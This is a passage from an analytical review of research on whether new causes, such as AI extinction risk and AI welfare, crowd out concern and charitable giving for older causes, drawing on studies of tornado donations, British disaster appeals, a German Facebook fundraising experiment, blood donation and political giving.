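*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. The first group became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall.

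The individual results are less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, but this effect was weaker when the researchers repeated the test. In the second, the same headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third, larger experiment found a small and statistically insignificant rise in these ratings. Together, the experiments are evidence against a large, immediate loss of concern, but they don't show that the concerns reliably strengthen each other.

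Reading five headlines is also very different from following a public debate for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals simply lose concern, but points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find little support for the fear that attention to existential risk distracts from AI's more immediate harms. They note that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They also cite an analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches and funding, had grown or held steady. They accept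 that some tradeoffs are possible, since removing bias from a model's training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

These examples don't show how much more governments might have done about present harms without the talk of extinction. The rise in interest in AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could have hidden a loss of attention to those harms. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

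AI welfare is a harder case for the complement view. The risks of extinction and bias are both reasons to be wary of AI, so evidence of one can make people more receptive to the other. Concern for AI welfare is based on the idea that AI systems may be victims. Someone who starts to feel sorry for a chatbot won't necessarily become more suspicious of its effects on people.

### Complaints about distraction as rivalry

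Few people object that a campaign for cleaner rivers distracts from road safety, although both campaigns need legislators' time. Some defenders of work on extinction risk therefore suspect that complaints about distraction often come from rivalry between groups competing mainly for credibility. On this account, if the public accepts that one group was right about a problem, it respects that group more and takes its other opinions more seriously. The group's opponents lose standing, and their own causes may suffer.

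This could explain why the argument over AI welfare is so bitter even though the cause receives so little money. Casilli's complaint, for instance, is partly about the ties between AI companies and the researchers who promote AI welfare. But a claim can be true whatever the motive for making it. A shelter's director may dislike the founders of an AI welfare fund and still be right that they have taken the shelter's donors.

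Rivalry can even cause the displacement people complain about. If reporters start treating one group as the authority on AI ethics, they may stop calling the other group, whose causes then get less coverage. A researcher could check this by counting how often reporters quote each group before and after a new issue arrives.

A complaint about distraction can rest on the belief that AI systems aren't conscious, as Suleyman's objection does. Figures on donations or news coverage can't settle whether they are.

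### Four conditions

On the conditional view, the mechanisms described by both sides are real, and which one prevails depends on how tight the limit is, how similar the causes are, the length of time studied, and whether the same people decide on both causes.

A tight limit forces a choice between causes, as when a committee has one hearing day left before the summer. But most limits can stretch somewhat. The political scientists Peter Mortensen and Henrik Seeberg describe legislative agendas as "limited but not fixed".

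Donors shift money more readily between similar causes. In *Some causes are more equal than others?*, Ek (2017) let participants in an experiment give money to two real charities and varied how far a gift to each would go, much as a matching donor does. Participants moved money between the charities in every version, but half as much when the two were very different as when they were very similar.

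Yet similar causes can also help each other more easily, because their movements can share members and methods. Minkoff found both effects. Once there were about 140 women's organizations, in the early 1970s, they began to hold back the founding of new ones, while Black organizations continued to encourage it. Perhaps causes help each other most when they are close enough to share skills but have separate supporters.

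The timing of requests matters because people can delay a gift or bring it forward. Reinstein expects more crowding out when requests come close together and donors can easily compare them. When more time passes between requests, the results are mixed, and some studies find no substitution. He says the evidence doesn't yet show how close together requests must be for crowding out to occur.

The last condition is whether the same people choose between the causes. Reinstein's earlier paper, *Does One Charitable Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?*, used data from an American survey of the same households, repeated between 2001 and 2007. Households that gave more to one type of charity tended to give more to others, but this doesn't show that the causes complement each other, because generous or wealthy households give more to everything. When Reinstein looked at changes within each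 household, many of the correlations turned negative, especially among larger donors. He suggests that large donors plan their giving across charities, while small donors respond to whatever appeal reaches them.

Suppose a foundation committee has $5 million for research on AI ethics and must spend all of it by June. The conditional view predicts that $1 million for AI welfare will mean $1 million less for work on bias and other topics. Now suppose a programmer who has never supported a charity gives $1,000 from her savings to an AI welfare fund. The view predicts that a teacher who donates monthly to famine relief will continue, because the programmer's gift uses none of the teacher's money and gives the teacher no reason to stop.

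Cairns and Slonim, whose work Reinstein summarizes, studied Catholic Masses where people knew that a second collection would follow the first. The conditions favored a loss to the first collection, because the same people decided on both within about an hour, often with only the cash they had brought. The second collection raised $7,695 and reduced the first by $1,708, a substitution rate of 0.22. The first collection did lose money, as the view predicts, but almost four-fifths of the money in the second did not come from the first.

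The conditional view is the easiest of the three to believe and the hardest to refute, because its supporters can choose among four conditions to explain almost any result afterwards. Minkoff found that Black protests were associated with slightly more feminist protests when Democrats had a strong advantage in Congress, and with about 1 percent fewer for each Black protest at other times. Adding this as a fifth condition would make the view fit past results better, but only predictions made before seeing the data should count as evidence for it.

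### Five questions

The views disagree on five questions that evidence can help to answer. The table gives each view in its strict form:

| Question | New causes take from old ones | Causes grow together | It depends on the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the total grow? | No | Yes, by at least as much as the new cause gains | Yes, where people have money or time to spare |
| Which causes lose? | Those whose supporters are already bored or discouraged | None, and related causes gain | Those that share a budget, a committee or donors with the new cause |
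| Is the loss lasting? | Yes, for as long as the new cause keeps its support | No, any early dip reverses | Only where the limit is lasting |
| Does lost attention become lost concern, money or policy? | Yes | No, because concern and organizations outlast the headlines | Only where these depend on continued publicity |
| Does helping one group weaken the motive to help another? | Yes, because sympathy runs out | No, helping becomes a habit | Yes, where either act satisfies the same wish to have helped |

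The easiest way to rule out the strict views is to look at the total. Suppose a new cause gains $100 million in a year. If total giving rises by $60 million because of it, both strict views are wrong. The result supports the conditional view only if the other $40 million came from the causes which that view predicted would lose money.

The civil rights movement is a useful example for the question about attention. Black protest had declined by 1968, but the number of Black organizations grew fastest in the early 1970s. A researcher who counted only marches would have concluded that the movement was collapsing, when it was actually building the organizations that would carry on its work.

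The last question is about motives, so we can't answer it from totals alone. Someone who stops giving to refugees after supporting an AI welfare fund may have run out of money, or may now care less about refugees. If she cares less, that should also show in choices that cost her no money, such as whether she would vote to let more refugees into the country.

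## Whether total giving rises when a new need appears

Economists have mostly used disasters to test whether total giving can grow. Donors can't plan for a tornado or an earthquake, so if their charity budgets are fixed, total giving should stay the same after one.

### Giving after deadly tornadoes

The broadest test of this kind is Deryugina and Marx's study of American tornadoes. It used the total donations that taxpayers deducted in each of almost 27,000 ZIP codes in 2002 and from 2004 to 2017. These totals include gifts to any registered charity, so a donor who shifted a gift from her church to tornado victims would not raise them. Only about 30 percent of American households itemized their deductions (listed them one by one), but those households made about 84 percent of all donations by individuals.

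The average deadly tornado killed four people, injured about 35 and destroyed over $50 million worth of property. Deryugina and Marx found that people in a given ZIP code gave more in years when tornadoes elsewhere in the state, more than 20 miles away, killed more people. A 1 percent rise in deaths went with a 0.0028 percent rise in donations. The percentage is small because most gifts in any year have nothing to do with tornadoes. To convert it to dollars, Deryugina and Marx calculated how much more people would have given if each of the 327 tornadoes had killed one more person. This gave their estimate of $2.21 million per death.

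This figure reflects how donors responded to the tornado's overall severity rather than the price they put on a death, because each additional death also came with about eight more injuries and $18.5 million more property damage. For comparison, median federal disaster aid was $2.98 million per death.

Several checks support the result. Deryugina and Marx found no link between donations and tornadoes that had not yet happened. They also found no statistically significant change in distant donors' giving in later years, so there is no clear sign that donors compensated by giving less the next year. The number of people claiming deductions did not change detectably either, so the rise probably doesn't come from people who already gave but had not reported it before. Tornadoes in neighboring states mostly had no detectable effect, perhaps because they got less local coverage or because people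 feel closer to victims in their own state.

The estimate is moderate evidence against a fixed budget. If budgets were fixed, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 4 percent of the time.

A rise in total giving doesn't rule out partial displacement, though. The total would rise by the same $2.21 million per death if donors gave tornado victims $3 million per death and took $790,000 of that from other charities.

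Tax deductions also leave out political donations. According to *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, these donations fell by 18.8 percent in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent.

### The charities near the donors

Tax totals don't show who received the money, so Deryugina and Marx looked for partial displacement in the annual returns that charities file. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado gained about $740,000 per death, with a standard error of $423,000. The extra donations came from farther away in the same state. If donors there had given to tornado relief by cutting their gifts to the local museum or food bank, charities in those areas should have lost money. Instead, their income rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

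In their May 2020 working paper, Deryugina and Marx went further and rejected substitution rates above 16 percent. To get this limit, they drew 10,000 random samples of states from their data and divided the change in local charities' income by the change in total giving in each sample. In 95 percent of the samples, local charities either gained or lost less than 19 cents for each dollar that total giving rose. At that limit, for every $1.19 donors sent to tornado victims, $1 would have been new giving and 19 cents, or 16 percent, would have been taken from local charities.

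Deryugina and Marx left the limit out of their revised manuscript of August 2020, and in the abstract of their 2021 article they report only that they found no negative effects on these charities.

The 16 percent figure was also less reliable than it sounds. Deryugina and Marx calculated it from tornadoes 20 to 100 miles away, because these gave the most precise results. The revised version counts all tornadoes in the state beyond 20 miles. For these, the working paper estimates that local charities gained $1.0 million per death, with a standard error of $1.24 million. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore includes a loss of about $1.4 million. Combined with the $1.9 million rise in total giving that the working paper found, that loss would mean a substitution rate of roughly 0.43. I would not rely on the 16 percent figure, though the tornado data show no sign that local charities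 lost donations.

Even a firm limit on losses would cover only charities near the donors. A national cancer charity could lose money without the researchers noticing, and so could a church, since congregations don't have to file returns. One local charity could also lose what another gained.

The study provides little evidence about poorer donors. In 2014, households with incomes below $50,000 filed 69 percent of tax returns but only 29 percent of those with itemized deductions. Deryugina told the Gies College of Business (2021) that she and her coauthor would have liked to break the results down by income but had only ZIP code totals. They think poorer households may have a more fixed charity budget.

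In a national survey that Deryugina and Marx cite, nearly 80 percent of households said their disaster giving had not affected their other giving. This is weak evidence, though, because people may be reluctant to admit that they cut a gift to charity.

### Early gifts after British disaster appeals

Scharf and colleagues used daily records from accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation, which people open to manage their donations. Unlike annual tax data, these records show what donors do from week to week. The account holders are unusually generous, and just over half would rank in the top tenth of British donors.

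When the Disasters Emergency Committee launches an appeal, broadcasters carry it on national television and radio, and the committee promotes it for two weeks. Scharf and colleagues compared donations in the twenty weeks after each appeal with donations at other times, allowing for the season, the day of the week and public holidays:

| Time since the appeal | Gifts to the committee and its members | Gifts to all other charities |
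|---|---|---|
| First five weeks | +381% | +10% |
| Weeks 6 to 10 | +54% | −6% |
| Weeks 11 to 15 | +12% | −4% |
| Weeks 16 to 20 | +4% | −3% |
| All twenty weeks | +71% | −1% |

The last two figures for weeks 16 to 20 are not statistically different from zero, and neither is the 1 percent loss over the whole period. Gifts to the appeal charities never fell below normal, so those gifts don't seem to have been early versions of later ones. Total giving from the accounts was almost 7 percent above normal. (Scharf and colleagues estimated the total separately from its parts, so the percentages don't add up exactly.)

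The early rise in giving to other charities is strange, because the disaster appeals were not for them. It came only from people who gave to those appeals, whereas extra fundraising by the other charities should have drawn gifts from all donors. The timing of gifts also counts against convenience as an explanation, even though someone who has logged in to help earthquake victims can easily make another gift. People who gave to both kinds of charity were less likely to do so on the same day in the five weeks after an appeal (42 percent) than at other times (52 percent).

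If the appeal charities' whole gain had come from other charities, those charities' income would have fallen by 4.5 percent, a loss that Scharf and colleagues reject. The standard error in the appendix to their published article implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 4 percent to a gain of about 2.5 percent. This interval only narrowly excludes full displacement, and it is easily consistent with half of the gain having come from other charities.

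Some charities can also lose donations even when the average effect is near zero. In the 2017 version of the paper, Scharf and colleagues estimated that health charities received about 5 percent less than normal over the twenty weeks.

Account holders can't withdraw money they have paid in, so all of it will eventually go to some charity. Part of the rise may therefore have come from money that donors would otherwise have given months later. Scharf and colleagues found no significant change in donations between appeals, which counts against a long dip, but those comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10 percent.

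Disaster appeals could be a special case, so Scharf and colleagues also looked at Britain's two big annual telethons, which raise money for continuing needs such as child poverty. Total giving rose after these too. Gifts to other charities went up slightly, though not significantly over the ten weeks, and this time no dip followed.

### How giving can rise when causes are substitutes

Scharf and colleagues conclude that the warm glow from giving to one charity can substitute for the warm glow from giving to another. This seems to conflict with their finding that other charities lost nothing overall, and they built a model to explain the apparent conflict.

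A donor in the model gets warm glow from giving to the charity running an appeal and from giving to all other charities. The appeal increases the warm glow from each pound given to that charity, so the donor can get the same warm glow from it for less money.

The result depends on two numbers. The first, *e*, is the percentage by which the donor increases her total warm glow when its overall price falls by 1 percent. The second, σ, is how readily she moves money toward the source that has become cheaper. If σ is 1, she gives more but splits it in the same proportions as before. Economists call the two sources substitutes if σ is above 1. With *p* as the appeal charity's usual share of her giving, the model says that for small changes:

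change in gifts to other charities = *p* × (*e* − σ) × change in warm glow per pound

Other charities therefore gain whenever *e* is larger than σ, even if the two sources are substitutes. Suppose the appeal charity normally gets 10 percent of donations, *e* is 3, and the appeal raises the warm glow from each pound by 10 percent:

| Value of σ | Gifts to the appeal charity | Gifts to other charities | Total giving |
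|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| 2 | +11% | +1% | +2% |
| 4 | +29% | −1% | +2% |

When σ is 2, the donor moves part of her giving toward the appeal charity, but her total giving rises by more than the amount she moves, so the other charity also receives more. Researchers who saw only that gifts to both charities had risen couldn't tell whether σ was above or below 1.

Researchers can learn more by continuing to watch donors after the appeal. The full model has two periods, and the appeal makes giving most attractive in the first but still has some effect in the second. Because the donor can move her giving between periods, she gives more in the first, both to charities the appeal supports and to others, and less in the second. This explains why other charities received early gifts.

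In weeks 6 to 10, gifts to the appeal charities were still 54 percent above normal, while gifts to other charities were 6 percent below. A general rise in generosity would have increased both, and donors giving earlier than planned would have reduced both. In the model, only substitution between the two groups of charities can raise gifts to one while lowering gifts to the other.

"Substitutes" has a weak meaning here, though. The model's equations imply that σ is above 1 whenever an appeal raises gifts to its own charity by a larger percentage than gifts to others, and almost any successful appeal does that. So the conclusion about warm glow doesn't show that other charities end up with less money.

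The model also leaves out people who give because they want a charity to achieve something. Ottoni-Wilhelm, one of its three authors, earlier ran the experiment on books for children after a fire, in which that motive was much stronger than warm glow. The pattern of early gifts is an observation, so it holds whether or not warm glow explains it.

### Matching grants for classrooms

An existing cause can also attract donors when their gifts to it start to buy more. Meer (2017), in *Does Fundraising Create New Giving?*, studied this on DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for things their classes need. Outside funders offered matching grants for some requests, so a donor's gift brought in additional money. Requests qualified based on their observable features rather than their popularity with donors.

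The matches raised giving to the requests that qualified. Meer found no sign that similar requests lost money, either at the time or later. This is a fairly demanding test, because donors could easily have switched from one classroom's request to another's.

But Meer followed gifts on a single website. A donor who gave an extra $30 there might have given $30 less to her local library, and Meer would have counted the $30 as new. The study therefore shows that requests on the site did not compete for a fixed amount, but it does not show that total giving rose.

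### Giving during the pandemic

Covid created new needs almost everywhere at once, so researchers have had no unaffected country to compare with. They have mostly compared places where many people died with places where fewer did.

Jaimovich (2024), in *The Intensive Margin of Altruism*, used the accounts of charities in England and Wales with annual incomes above £500,000. Between 2015–19 and 2022, donations to health charities grew by about 19 percent in areas with above-median death rates and by about 3 percent elsewhere. The health charities' other income, such as investment returns and legacies, didn't follow this pattern, which suggests that donors were responding to the deaths and not that these charities were growing faster in general.

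These figures are amounts of money rather than shares, but they don't add up to total giving. Jaimovich also found that health charities' lead over other charities in donations grew more in areas with more deaths. That could be because health charities received more or because the others received less, so we can't tell from this finding whether total giving rose or donations moved between causes.

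*Do crises increase parochial behavior?* (2026) provides evidence closer to the question. In it, Jaimovich, Smith and Xu compared English charities that work only in their local area with those that work regionally, nationally or abroad. During the pandemic, donations rose above their previous trend by 24.5 percent at the local charities and by 15.9 percent at the others. If people had only moved a fixed sum closer to home, donations to the others should have fallen. However, the figures cover only larger charities and rest on the assumption that the old trend would have continued without the pandemic.

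In the same paper, the share of giving that went to local charities rose by 0.4 percentage points, from an average of about 17 percent, among more than 60,000 holders of Charities Aid Foundation accounts. This doesn't necessarily mean that other charities received less, because donors who give more in total can increase both their local share and the amount they give elsewhere. Suppose a donor gave £1,000 a year, £170 of it locally. If she now gives £1,100 and the local share is 17.4 percent, her local gifts rise to £191 and her other gifts rise from £830 to £909.

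The study's strongest evidence for displacement concerns disasters abroad. Jaimovich and colleagues examined account holders' responses to ten appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, four of them after the pandemic began. Before Covid, an appeal raised the chance that someone gave to the committee or its members in a given month by about 1.6 percentage points. After the pandemic began, donors in areas with many deaths became less responsive than donors elsewhere by 0.3 points, nearly a fifth of the pre-pandemic response. The difference was in the same direction for all four appeals, including those for Afghanistan and Ukraine, though it was not statistically significant for Ukraine.

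Lost income is probably not the reason, since the areas with the most deaths were not the ones with the largest economic losses. Jaimovich and colleagues think that people with more Covid around them worried more about their own communities. If so, a need at home reduced help to strangers abroad, even while donations to charities in general were rising. However, the measure records only whether people gave, not how much.

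Other crises don't always have this effect. Jaimovich and colleagues cite research by Méon and Verwimp, who found that donations to an international campaign increased after a storm hit an open-air festival. In that case people were also raising money for the storm's victims, which may have reminded donors of other causes.

### After the "decidedly mixed" verdict

In 2019 the economists Laura Gee and Jonathan Meer reviewed research on whether people have a fixed "altruism budget", the total they are willing to give. They called the evidence "decidedly mixed", in a passage quoted by Deryugina and Marx. An earlier study by Meer found no crowding out, but another study, which Deryugina and Marx also cite, found that offering people rewards for giving blood in one place reduced donations elsewhere.

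Later work has made the strict fixed-budget view hard to defend. Total giving rose among American taxpayers after tornadoes and among British account holders after disaster appeals. Both groups are better off or more generous than most people, but they also supply most of the money that charities get from individuals. The 2019 verdict on partial displacement still holds, because neither study detected an average loss to other charities and neither could have ruled out a substantial one. Adena and Hager found signs of displacement between related causes in a Facebook experiment.

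In May 2020, Deryugina and Marx expected their result to hold in other situations where new needs arise. By August, they had narrowed this claim to natural disasters and similar shocks, and wrote that whether other causes displace giving "remains to be seen".

Evidence from disasters may understate how much new moral causes displace older ones, because supporting a moral cause differs from giving after a disaster. Someone can pay for a single $50 gift to tornado victims by skipping a dinner out. If she starts giving $50 a month to a campaign that may last for decades, she has to find the money every month and is more likely to reconsider her other donations.

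## Which causes lose when donors do shift their giving

According to the similarity hypothesis, a donor who pays for a new cause by cutting her other gifts will mostly cut gifts to similar causes, because they satisfy the same wish to help. A new children's charity would then take more from other children's charities than from museums. If this is right, researchers who look only at average giving to all other charities could miss large losses at a few of them.

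### A nationwide experiment on Facebook

Adena and Hager (2025), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, tested the effect of Facebook advertisements for Save the Children. They sorted 7,686 of Germany's 8,181 postal codes into groups of six with similar expected donations. In each group, they randomly chose four postal codes where Facebook would show the charity's fundraising videos and two where it would not. The campaign ran for 14 days in November 2017 and reached about 1.9 million people. They tracked donations until the end of December to see whether people had only made their Christmas donations earlier.

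The campaign raised gifts to Save the Children by an estimated €17.65 per million inhabitants per day, above the €129 given in areas without the videos. Over 52 days and 52 million people, that comes to about €48,000, compared with €33,700 spent on the advertisements. The evidence of an increase is stronger for the number of gifts, which rose by about 12 percent.

To look for losses elsewhere, Adena and Hager obtained records of online gifts to an alliance of 23 charities that work in humanitarian aid, international relief and support for children. By chance, giving to these charities had differed between the two sets of postal codes before the campaign began. Adena and Hager dealt with this in two ways. They either adjusted for how much each area had given before, or compared how much giving had changed in each area:

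| | Change per million inhabitants per day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Save the Children | +€17.65 | −€1 to +€37 |
| 23 similar charities, adjusting for earlier giving | −€24.89 | −€83 to +€33 |
| 23 similar charities, comparing changes | −€59.19 | −€124 to +€5 |

Only the larger estimated loss is statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level. The smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth. The gap between them suggests that people in the video areas happened to give more to the 23 charities before the campaign. If a few unusually large gifts caused that difference, giving there would have fallen back even without the campaign, and a comparison of changes would include that fall in the estimated loss.

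The evidence on similarity comes from betterplace.org, Germany's largest donation platform, which labels projects by subject. During the two weeks of the campaign, children's projects lost about €41 per million inhabitants per day compared with other projects in the same postal codes, a statistically significant difference. Over the full 52 days, the average loss was only €9 and could easily have arisen by chance.

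Most of the early loss seems to have persisted, even though the average daily loss was smaller over the longer period. A loss of €41 a day for 14 days comes to about €570 per million people, and €9.45 a day for 52 days comes to about €490, although the figure for the longer period is very imprecise.

### How the loss can exceed the gain

Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the 23 charities lost between €1.40 and €3.40 for each euro that Save the Children gained. On the smaller estimate, they lost about €67,000. Charities as a group would then have been about €53,000 worse off, including the cost of the advertisements, which is the kind of waste Rose-Ackerman warned about.

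Donors couldn't have caused this just by moving their gifts from one charity to another, because total giving would have stayed the same. Adena and Hager suggest two other explanations. One is that Save the Children's videos took Facebook advertising space from other charities, whose ads then appeared more often in the areas without the videos.

This could produce an apparent loss even if the other charities lost nothing. Suppose they would have raised €50 per million people everywhere, and the video areas have twice as many people as the others. If the charities move advertisements out of the video areas, they might raise €45 per million people there and €60 elsewhere. Their average is still €50, but comparing the two sets of areas would show a loss of €15 per million people.

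The other explanation is that regular donors switched to Save the Children and gave it less than they had given their previous charities. Someone might cancel a €30 monthly gift to a refugee charity and give Save the Children €10 a month instead. The refugee charity would lose €3 for each euro that Save the Children gained, and total giving would fall.

Chance is at least as good an explanation as either of these. The interval around the smaller estimate includes both zero loss and a loss more than four times the gain.

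Adena and Hager also estimate that the campaign increased gifts from nearby postal codes, perhaps because commuters saw the videos or people told their friends. Including this effect raises the gain from about €18 to €170 per million people per day, which would make the other charities' losses look small, but the €170 figure can't be right. On average, about two-thirds of the postal codes within 30 kilometers had videos, so by the same estimate the campaign would have added about €153 in the areas without videos. Those areas gave only €129 altogether, which means they would have given less than nothing without the campaign.

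The Facebook experiment is still the best field evidence that similar causes lose donations when donors shift their giving. Its results suggest that some displacement is more likely than not, but give little idea of how much.

### Blood donors and classrooms

Blood donors have a stricter limit than people who give money because they must wait weeks before donating again. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim studied rewards at American blood drives. According to the summary in *Demand for Giving to Multiple Charities* (Filiz-Ozbay and Uler, 2018), rewards increased donations, but many donors came from neighboring drives that offered less.

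The same can happen between blood and plasma, the liquid part of blood, which donors can give separately. In Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (2025), *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, an extra thank-you coupon raised plasma donations by 7.1 percent a month over six months and lowered blood donations at donation centers by 3.3 percent. These are percentages of different totals, so they don't show how many blood donations each extra plasma donation replaced. A survey suggested that some people took the extra coupon as a sign that plasma was needed more. Donors who switch for that reason are trying to help where the need is greatest, but blood banks still lose their donations.

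Similar causes don't always lose, however. Meer's study of DonorsChoose looked at classroom requests, which are very similar to one another, and found that matching grants for some requests did not detectably reduce giving to the others. Perhaps similarity matters most when donors have nothing else to cut. They can fund a second classroom by spending less on clothes, but can't give blood twice in one afternoon.

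### Why laboratory donors have less room

Laboratory experiments let researchers directly vary how similar charities are. Ek found that people moved less money between very different charities than between similar ones, which is the clearest support for the similarity hypothesis. However, people still moved some money between even the most dissimilar charities.

Filiz-Ozbay and Uler offered participants a rebate on gifts to one of two real charities, so that a $1 gift might cost the donor only 75 cents. Their model predicted that the rebate would reduce gifts to the other charity if the two were substitutes but not if they were complements, and the experiments supported both predictions.

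Participants in such experiments usually divide a sum that the researchers give them, which makes displacement more likely. Suppose a participant has $10 and plans to give $4 to each of two charities and keep $2. She then watches a moving video and wants to give the first charity $8. She can take $2 of the extra $4 from the money she meant to keep, but the other $2 has to come from the second charity. At home, she could have taken the whole $4 from her bank account.

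Filiz-Ozbay and Uler's experiment had such a limit, since nobody could give away more than the starting sum even if the rebates would have covered the difference. But much of the data came from people who hadn't reached the limit, so the limit can't explain all the shifting. People may also treat money from an experimenter as a separate budget and never think of adding their own.

Research on the Ice Bucket Challenge shows how much the setting can matter. In the summer of 2014, people around the world filmed themselves being drenched in ice water to raise money for research on ALS, a fatal disease of the nervous system. Harwell and colleagues ran a laboratory study of a video campaign for one charity. According to Filiz-Ozbay and Uler, the campaign left total donations unchanged, so the promoted charity's gain came entirely at the expense of other charities.

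*Social media charity campaigns and pro-social behaviour* reports the opposite pattern among British households, finding that exposure to the challenge made people more likely to donate money and to volunteer. These effects lasted less than a year, but people who gave up to £100 also increased their donations, and that increase lasted longer. The study didn't limit people to a sum from an experimenter, so it is more relevant to real campaigns. However, people who saw the challenge may have differed from those who didn't in ways that are hard to allow for, such as having more sociable friends.

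Donors in laboratory experiments don't always take from one cause to support another, either. Krieg and Samek had people contribute to two group projects at the same time. When the researchers offered a bonus for contributing to one, people gave more to both.

New causes can also hurt older ones by dividing their donors. Corazzini and colleagues studied projects that needed a minimum amount to go ahead, and found that adding more of them could reduce total giving. Suppose two villages each need $10,000 for a well and donors have $12,000. If the donors split the money evenly, neither village gets a well.

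### Disaster relief and political campaigns

*Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Pinar Yildirim and three coauthors, found substantial shifting between gifts to disaster relief and gifts to political candidates. The similarity hypothesis predicts little, because helping disaster victims and helping a candidate win an election are very different aims. The paper compared the American Red Cross's donation records for 2006 to 2011 with reported gifts to candidates. During the six weeks after foreign disasters that killed at least 400 people, Red Cross giving was 34.9 percent higher and political giving was 18.8 percent lower. Neither had changed detectably in the two weeks before.

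These figures imply a crowding-out elasticity of about 0.53, meaning a 1 percent rise in Red Cross giving went with a 0.53 percent fall in political giving. By comparison, Yildirim and colleagues cite an experiment by Reinstein that found an elasticity of 0.37 between charities.

To look for the reverse effect, the researchers also compared neighboring American counties in different television markets, where residents see different numbers of political advertisements. Spending 10 percent more on these advertisements raised political donations by about 0.22 percent and lowered Red Cross donations by about 0.13 percent. Red Cross donations therefore fell by about 0.59 percent for each 1 percent rise in political donations.

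An elasticity of 0.59 doesn't mean that charities lose 59 cents for each extra political dollar, because the two percentages apply to different amounts. Yildirim and colleagues put average weekly giving per county at $13,451 for politics and $16,801 for disaster relief. The conversion takes three steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in political giving from one extra dollar | 1 ÷ 13,451 | 0.0074% |
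| Resulting fall in disaster relief | 0.59 × 0.0074% | 0.0044% |
| The fall in dollars | 0.0044% × 16,801 | $0.74 |

Charities therefore lose about 74 cents for each extra dollar given to politics. The paper and the abstract of its published version give the figure as 33 cents, which appears to be a mistake. The printed calculation seems to use a base-10 logarithm in one step and a natural logarithm in the next, which makes the answer too small by a factor of about 2.3. The paper is correct that each extra dollar given to disaster relief reduces political giving by 42 cents. In laboratory experiments by the same researchers, each extra dollar given to politics reduced giving to charities by 68 to 80 cents, which fits 74 cents much better than 33.

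Even the corrected figure depends on a large assumption, that other relief charities lose the same percentage of donations as the Red Cross. The Red Cross donations in the data averaged only $65 per county per week, which Yildirim and colleagues scaled up to $16,801 to match their estimate of all American disaster relief. If only the Red Cross donations in the data fell, the loss would be less than a third of a cent per political dollar.

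The same arithmetic matters for small new causes. The substitution rate equals the elasticity times the old cause's income divided by the new cause's income. If a new cause receives $10 million a year and an older one $10 billion, an elasticity of just 0.001, which a researcher might easily dismiss as harmless, means that the older cause loses a dollar for every dollar the new one gains.

Yildirim and colleagues also used tax records to check whether political advertising affects giving beyond the Red Cross. They found that 10 percent more spending on advertisements lowered total charitable deductions by 0.14 percent over a two-year election cycle. They take this as support for their main result, but the loss is too large for donors to have simply moved the money to politics. Americans were deducting about $170 billion in donations a year, so a 0.14 percent drop is roughly $240 million. Individuals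 gave political campaigns about $1.55 billion a year, so a 0.22 percent rise is just over $3 million.

Donors wouldn't cut $240 million from charity to give politicians $3 million. Political advertisements might instead put people off giving in general, or the neighboring counties might differ in some way the researchers didn't allow for. The same cause could also explain the fall in Red Cross donations, which was almost the same percentage. The advertising results are therefore weak evidence that donors pay for political gifts by cutting charitable ones.

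The disaster results are more convincing, since American politics doesn't cause foreign earthquakes. But a shared budget may not explain them either. The average Red Cross gift was $60, while most recorded political gifts were over $200, so a donor who gave to the Red Cross instead of a candidate would have had money left over. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that both gifts may provide the same warm glow. News of a disaster might also take attention away from the campaign, so fewer people think of giving to a candidate.

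Other evidence on political giving is mixed. Using American household surveys from 1990 to 2001 and differences in tax rates, Yörük concluded that people who gave more to charity also became more likely to give to politics. Yildirim and colleagues object that tax rates may be related to wealth and generosity, which could produce this pattern on their own. Cagé and Guillot studied changes to French tax deductions and found that charitable and political gifts replace each other. Together with the disaster results, this evidence makes substitution more likely, which means a cause can lose donors to something that hardly resembles it.

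### When volunteers give money instead

Donors can also cut back on help other than money. *Altruism budgets or benevolence constraints?* (Costa-Font, Salyga and Machado, 2026) distinguishes an altruism budget, a fixed amount of money for good causes, from a benevolence constraint, a wider limit on helping that also covers volunteering and giving blood. A person with a benevolence constraint might give more money to one charity without giving less to any other, but stop volunteering at a food bank.

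Costa-Font and colleagues used a Dutch survey that followed the same people from 2003 to 2019. In that period, the Netherlands introduced a tax break for gifts to culture and the arts, and charities ran a large emergency appeal for Syrian refugees and victims of Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines. The researchers found no evidence that people had a fixed amount of money to give. But people who donated to the emergency appeal volunteered about 4.5 fewer hours a month afterwards.

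*Altruism in Health and Other Domains* (Costa-Font and Machado, 2020), a presentation based on the same survey, reports average volunteering of between 6.5 and 8 hours for the groups it compares. If those figures are also monthly, the fall among donors was more than half of a typical person's volunteering. A bank transfer takes a few minutes, so lack of time can't explain the fall. Donors may have felt that they had done their share.

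This comparison is weak because people chose whether to give to the appeal, and donors may have been about to cut their volunteering anyway. Someone starting a demanding new job, for example, might have more money to give and less time to help. The tax break is useful here because the government introduced it, rather than donors choosing it. In 2020, Costa-Font and Machado reported that it had not reduced other kinds of helping. But a tax break is much less moving than a refugee crisis, so it may not give people the same feeling of having helped.

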